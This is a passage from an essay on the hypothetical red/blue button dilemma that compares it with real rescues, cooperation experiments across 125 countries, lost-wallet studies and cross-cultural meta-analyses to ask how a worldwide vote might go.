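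Rand and Epstein think that the habit of cooperating, which Rand had proposed to explain quick generosity in the laboratory, can also lead people to help when helping might kill them. Savage holds almost the opposite view, that people are selfish by instinct and follow social rules when they have time. Laboratory work on fast decisions has not settled the matter, and Rand and Epstein's study of medallists can't settle it because it included only people who helped. Suppose 1,000 people witness an emergency, 900 act on impulse and 100 stop to think, and a tenth of each group attempts a rescue. Then 90 of the 100 rescuers acted on impulse, but so did 810 of the 900 people who stayed back, and impulse made nobody more likely to help.

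People who stay back may have thought carefully about the risk. In *Context of water transport related drownings in Bangladesh* (2019), a student explains that if he went into the water to save someone, the drowning person would grab him and both would die. Others recalled would-be rescuers who had drowned this way. Crew members instead threw ropes and bamboo sticks, which can save a life but are unlikely to earn the thrower a Carnegie medal because the risk is small.

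The interviews also leave out medallists who died. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died in the attempt. A comparison group would help with some of these problems. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (2023) compared 347 exceptional altruists, including 27 Carnegie medallists, with ordinary people and found the altruists more unselfish. A better comparison would be with people who faced the same emergencies and did not step in, but nobody keeps a list of them.

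### How these dangers differ from the buttons

None of these emergencies had the same rules as the button dilemma:

| | Sinking ship | Bombed train | Carnegie rescue | Button dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the helper see who needs help?** | Usually | Usually | Usually | No |
| **How long is there to decide?** | Minutes to hours | Minutes or longer | Often a minute or more | The rules set no limit |
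| **Does the helper know the odds?** | No | No | No | No, they depend on hidden votes |
| **Can one person's help be enough?** | Often | Often | Usually | Only if blue is one vote short |
| **Can others see the choice?** | Usually | Usually | Often | No |

A drowning person they can see probably moves people more than billions of unknown blue pressers. That difference alone suggests that rescues overstate how many people would press blue, except perhaps among voters who picture their own child in the next room. The effect of having no time pressure is harder to predict, because voters would have time to remember that decent people help others, as Savage might expect, but also to work out that red is safe.

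Rescuers and voters both have to guess the odds, though a rescuer can look at the fire or the river. The share of medallists who died in 2016, 13%, gives a rough idea of the risks some people accept. Suppose a rescuer has that chance of dying and an 80% chance of saving one person who would otherwise die. The attempt is worth the risk for anyone who values a stranger's life at least 0.16 times as much as their own. The threshold for pressing blue is similar, at 0.13, for a voter who expects 60% of people to press it, give or take ten points. But the medal goes to people who took unusually large risks, so the risk of dying in most rescues is probably below 13%.

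The two risks may be equally worthwhile on paper, but they probably don't feel the same. Someone who pulls a driver from a burning car knows whom they have saved, while a blue presser will almost certainly have saved nobody. The fight near London Bridge was a little more like the buttons, because more than one person took on the attacker and each was probably safer with the others there. But unlike people choosing a button, they could see who else was joining in.

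Being seen can also push people to help. A man who took a lifeboat seat on the Titanic while women waited might have been confronted by an armed officer and later criticized in the newspapers. People voting in private don't face these pressures.

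## Differences between countries

No published poll appears to have asked comparable groups in different countries about the button dilemma. YouGov polled only Americans, and polls on X don't show where voters live. Evidence about national differences therefore comes from other games and from surveys. In the largest of these studies, in 121 of 125 countries, most people chose to give up money for a shared cause that also needed a stranger's help, but the share ranged from 28% to 92% across countries.

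### One choice in 125 countries

*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-shot game added to the Gallup World Poll, which interviews random samples of people by telephone or in person. The game had 50,339 participants, typically about 420 per country. The researchers told each participant that their partner would be a stranger from their own country. In the American version, each player could take either $100 or $70. If both took $70, the researchers would also give $400 to a charity that fights global warming.

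In this threshold game, the donation goes ahead only if both players take $70. A player who takes $70 when the other takes $100 gives up $30 for nothing. As with the blue button, a selfish player never has a reason to take the risk. But a player who takes $70 loses the $30 even if the donation goes ahead, whereas a blue presser loses nothing if blue wins.

After weighting countries by population, Andre and colleagues found that 69% of people took the smaller sum. The share was 56% in sub-Saharan Africa, 62% in North Africa and the Middle East, 83% in Western Europe and 86% in Australia and New Zealand. Egypt had the lowest share, at 28%, while Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan had the highest, at 91% to 92%. The chance that two random people from the same country would both cooperate by taking the smaller sum varied even more, from 8% to 84%.

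Some of this variation could come from what people expect their partners to do. Someone who thinks their partner is 69% likely to cooperate can give up $30 to add an expected $276 to the donation, which is worthwhile if they value a dollar for the charity at 11 cents or more of their own money. If they think the chance is only 28%, they would have to value it at 27 cents or more. Two people who care equally about the climate might therefore choose differently because they live in different countries. People did expect more cooperation in countries where more people cooperated, and the correlation between countries' average expectations and actual cooperation rates was about 0.57.

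The stakes were much smaller than they sound, however. The researchers planned to pay only one in ten participants in a single country, drawn at random from 114. Each player in those countries had about a one in 1,140 chance of their choice counting, so giving up $30 cost them less than three cents on average. In the other 11 countries, the choice was hypothetical. Even a one-in-ten chance of payment made no visible difference in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' experiment, so the 69% is closer to a poll result than to behaviour with real stakes. Some of the national differences may also reflect opinions about global warming, since countries with stronger social norms in favour of climate action had higher cooperation rates.

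### The same countries in other games

If some nations were generally more cooperative than others, their ranking should stay roughly the same from one game to the next. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) provides a good comparison. In this study, 18,411 people from online panels each made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time and no feedback. Players received ten units of money and chose how many to give to their partner, and the researchers doubled the amount given. Most of the money was hypothetical, but real payments made no clear difference in the three countries where the researchers tested them.

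People gave away 41.5% of their units on average. Country averages ran from 34% in Japan to 49% in Bolivia, a much narrower range than in the climate game. Egyptians, who came last in that game, gave 41%, and people in Taiwan gave 43%. Andre and colleagues found a weak positive relationship between the two games' results across all 42 countries, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. A country's result in one game therefore does little to predict its result in the other.

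An earlier experiment shows that changing a game's rules can change how countries rank. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a linear public goods game. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the researchers chose university students from middle-class and upper-class families to keep the groups socially similar. The students played in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Over ten rounds, the average contribution per round ranged from about 5 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen.

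In another ten rounds, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions in Melbourne nearly tripled to 14 tokens, but in Athens they stayed at about 6. Herrmann and colleagues found that players in some cities punished generous people as much as free riders, sometimes enough to cancel out the benefit of allowing punishment. This "antisocial punishment" was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. Nobody can punish someone for pressing red in a private vote, so the rounds without punishment are the better guide to how people would choose between the buttons. By that measure alone, Melbourne would seem the least cooperative of the 16 cities.

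All these studies recruited people from modern nations, many of them students or internet users. Joseph Henrich and co-authors (2005) studied 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Their main experiment was the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The average offer was about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who rarely work with people outside their families, and more than half among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews. Each of these two groups had only about 20 pairs of players, but across the 15 societies offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on working with others.

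The Lamalera hunt whales, which is a real-life stag hunt because a boat can't go out without enough rowers. When they played the ultimatum game, they may have been applying a familiar rule about sharing the catch. A large offer in that game isn't always generous, though, because a selfish player who fears rejection will make one too. The button dilemma might likewise remind people in different places of different things, such as a vaccination campaign, a lifeboat or a village work party.

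### Compatriots and foreigners

Romano and colleagues told participants that some partners came from their own country and others from a named foreign country, and gave no nationality for the rest. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The difference averaged about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), which psychologists usually call a small effect, and it varied little between countries. It was about as large when choices were private as when participants knew the researchers would publish them online under a nickname.

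In the button dilemma, even an Indian or Chinese voter shares a nationality with fewer than one in five of the other voters. The climate game paired people with compatriots, so it may overstate how willing they would be to take a risk that depends on foreigners. Romano's participants expected compatriots to give them more than foreigners would. Suppose an American voter expects 65% of Americans to press blue but 45% of everyone else. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so this voter should expect a blue share of about 46%.

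People's expectations about how much other nationalities will cooperate can be badly wrong. In Dorrough and Glöckner's *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation* (2016), representative samples from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, 1,200 people in all, played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas knowing only their partner's nationality. How much they expected that nationality to cooperate predicted their own choices better than anything else the study measured. People from different countries largely shared the same stereotypes, but the nationalities they expected to cooperate most tended to cooperate less.

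The Max Planck Society's *Clichés about nations govern our actions* reports that participants often expected Japanese players to be very cooperative, but the Japanese expected little from others and cooperated less than people had predicted. Participants expected little from Israelis, who were in fact quite willing to share. Besides being influenced by stereotypes, people favoured partners from their own country and from poorer countries, so they cooperated more with Mexicans and Indians than they expected those players to cooperate with them.

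People may also assume that foreigners behave like people in their own country. *In Wrong Anticipation* describes an investment game with students in Germany, Israel and the Palestinian territories. Students receiving money predicted fairly well how much investors from their own country would send, but did much worse with foreign investors because they expected those investors to follow the customs of the students' own country. An American who has seen blue win every poll could make the same mistake about people in other countries.

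Differences in expectations may explain much of the gap between countries. In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) measured people's expectations separately from their willingness to match others' contributions. Participants in Morocco and Turkey contributed less to a one-shot public goods game than those in Britain and the United States, mainly because they expected others to contribute less. Their willingness to match contributions was similar in all four countries. If the same is true of the buttons, people in a country with a red majority might care about strangers as much as people elsewhere do.

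### Lost wallets

Unlike all these participants, the people in Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues' *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019) did not know that they were in a study. Research assistants visited 355 cities in 40 countries and handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, theatres, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices. Each wallet was a clear plastic case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner.

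Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. Money raised the share in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held a larger sum, $94.15, the combined share rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Adding a key, useful only to the owner, raised reporting in those countries by nine points, so concern for the owner seems to have mattered. People surveyed there also said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Another 299 people, asked to predict the American results, expected reporting to fall from 73% to 55% as the amount grew.

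The average reporting rate ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and most of this variation remained after accounting for national wealth. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, rates were highest in Switzerland and Norway and lowest in China and Morocco, with the United States around the middle. In Romano's game, by contrast, Americans gave more than people from any other country except Bolivia.

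The wallet experiment is much better evidence of how people treat strangers than a hypothetical question is. It is less useful for predicting a threshold vote, because an employee can help the owner alone and risks only a few minutes. Local habits may also affect how many employees email the owner. Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and found a similarly low rate of emails, but many employees who had not emailed had kept the wallet safe for its owner.

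It is also unclear how well the games predict what people in different countries do outside them. Andre and colleagues found that countries with more cooperation in the climate game had more blood donors and higher COVID-19 vaccination rates. Where cooperation was 12 percentage points higher, the share of the population that had received at least one dose was about 8 points higher. But *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Romano, Spadaro and colleagues, 2021), which covered 41 societies, found that a society's levels of cooperation and trust were not consistently linked to its response to the pandemic.

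### How much countries really differ

One large review suggests that the differences are small. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies, using games such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. After accounting for ten features of the experiments, it found that cooperation varied very little between societies. Religion, trust, the rule of law and the other explanations tested did not predict which societies cooperated more. Cooperation also varied little between American states and regions.

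Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a big difference. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about their altruism, trust, willingness to take risks and three other traits. Countries differed clearly, but the differences between them accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in each trait. In the climate game, countries' cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, so nationality accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in people's choices. In Romano's game, the standard deviation was under 4 points, and nationality probably accounted for about 1% of the variation. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what any one person will do, even when national averages differ widely.

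The methods differed too. Andre and colleagues note that about 85% of the studies in the meta-analysis used students or other unrepresentative groups, and that 80% used Western samples. Many countries therefore had few studies, and those studies used different group sizes, payments and rules. Spadaro and colleagues had to adjust for these differences statistically, and errors in these adjustments could hide real variation. The use of students is probably not the main problem, because countries' scores still showed no relationship with the scores from the meta-analysis when Andre and colleagues counted only their younger, better-educated participants.

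Another possibility is that the differences between countries depend on the game. A country might rank high when the money goes to a climate charity, near the middle when it goes to another player and low when players can punish one another. Averaging over hundreds of different games would then make most countries look alike. The weak agreement between the climate game and Romano's game and Melbourne's recovery once punishment was possible both fit this explanation. People may expect strangers to be trustworthy in one situation and not in another, which could be why the differences change. If so, only a survey using the button question, rather than a general ranking of countries, could show which ones would choose blue.

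### From American polls to a world vote

Even a difference between countries that would rightly count as negligible in a meta-analysis could decide the result. Suppose 48% of one population would press blue and 52% of another. Only the second would cross the threshold and save everyone, yet a researcher would have to question about 2,450 people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

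In the button dilemma, the whole world votes together, so a country with 48% blue would be safe if enough people elsewhere pressed blue. The most populous countries therefore matter most. The seven largest have about half of the world's people, and Romano and colleagues studied all of them:

| Country | Share of world population | Average share given away in Romano's game |
|---|---|---|
| India | 18% | 37% |
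| China | 17% | 36% |
| United States | 4% | 48% |
| Indonesia | 3% | 35% |
| Pakistan | 3% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 41% |
| Brazil | 3% | 39% |

Weighted by population, people in these countries gave away about 38%, ten percentage points less than Americans. The best polls of the button dilemma come from the United States, which is unusually cooperative on this measure. But the samples came from online panels, which miss people without internet access, and less than a quarter of the Pakistani participants were women.

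The American vote would hardly affect the result. For blue to win, the rest of the world would need a blue share of about 48% if every American pressed blue and about 52% if none did.

Adjusting the American polls for India using results from other games gives different estimates depending on the game. In YouGov's standard version, 77% of American respondents chose blue, leaving out the unsure. Indians gave away about three quarters as much as Americans in Romano's experiment, and if blue votes followed the same ratio, about 59% of Indians would choose blue. In *Cooperation, decision time, and culture*, an online experiment with participants from the same two countries, 75% of Americans and 45% of Indians cooperated before they had any experience of the other players. That ratio would give blue only 46% in India. Using one estimate instead of the other would change the worldwide blue share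 by more than two points. Neither ratio is a sound basis for a forecast, because no one has shown that giving away money and pressing blue vary together across countries.

English-language polls on X don't represent other countries well, even though foreigners can vote in them. The polls leave out people who can't read English or don't use the site, which China blocks. Foreigners who do answer are likely to be younger, richer and more familiar with American internet culture than their compatriots.

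Translating a question might also change how the same people answer it, as rewording it in English could. The colours have different associations in different countries. In Britain, blue is the Conservatives' colour and red is Labour's, the reverse of the American pattern. In China, red stands for good luck and the Communist Party.

The climate game shows that a better survey is possible. A poll of 50,000 people, with random samples from more than 100 countries, would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point before weighting. Pollsters could test the translations beforehand, as Andre and colleagues did in six countries, and replace red and blue with colours that have no local political meaning. They could also ask people how they expect their compatriots and foreigners to vote. If 55% worldwide chose blue, sampling error could not plausibly explain the majority, but hypothetical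 bias still could.
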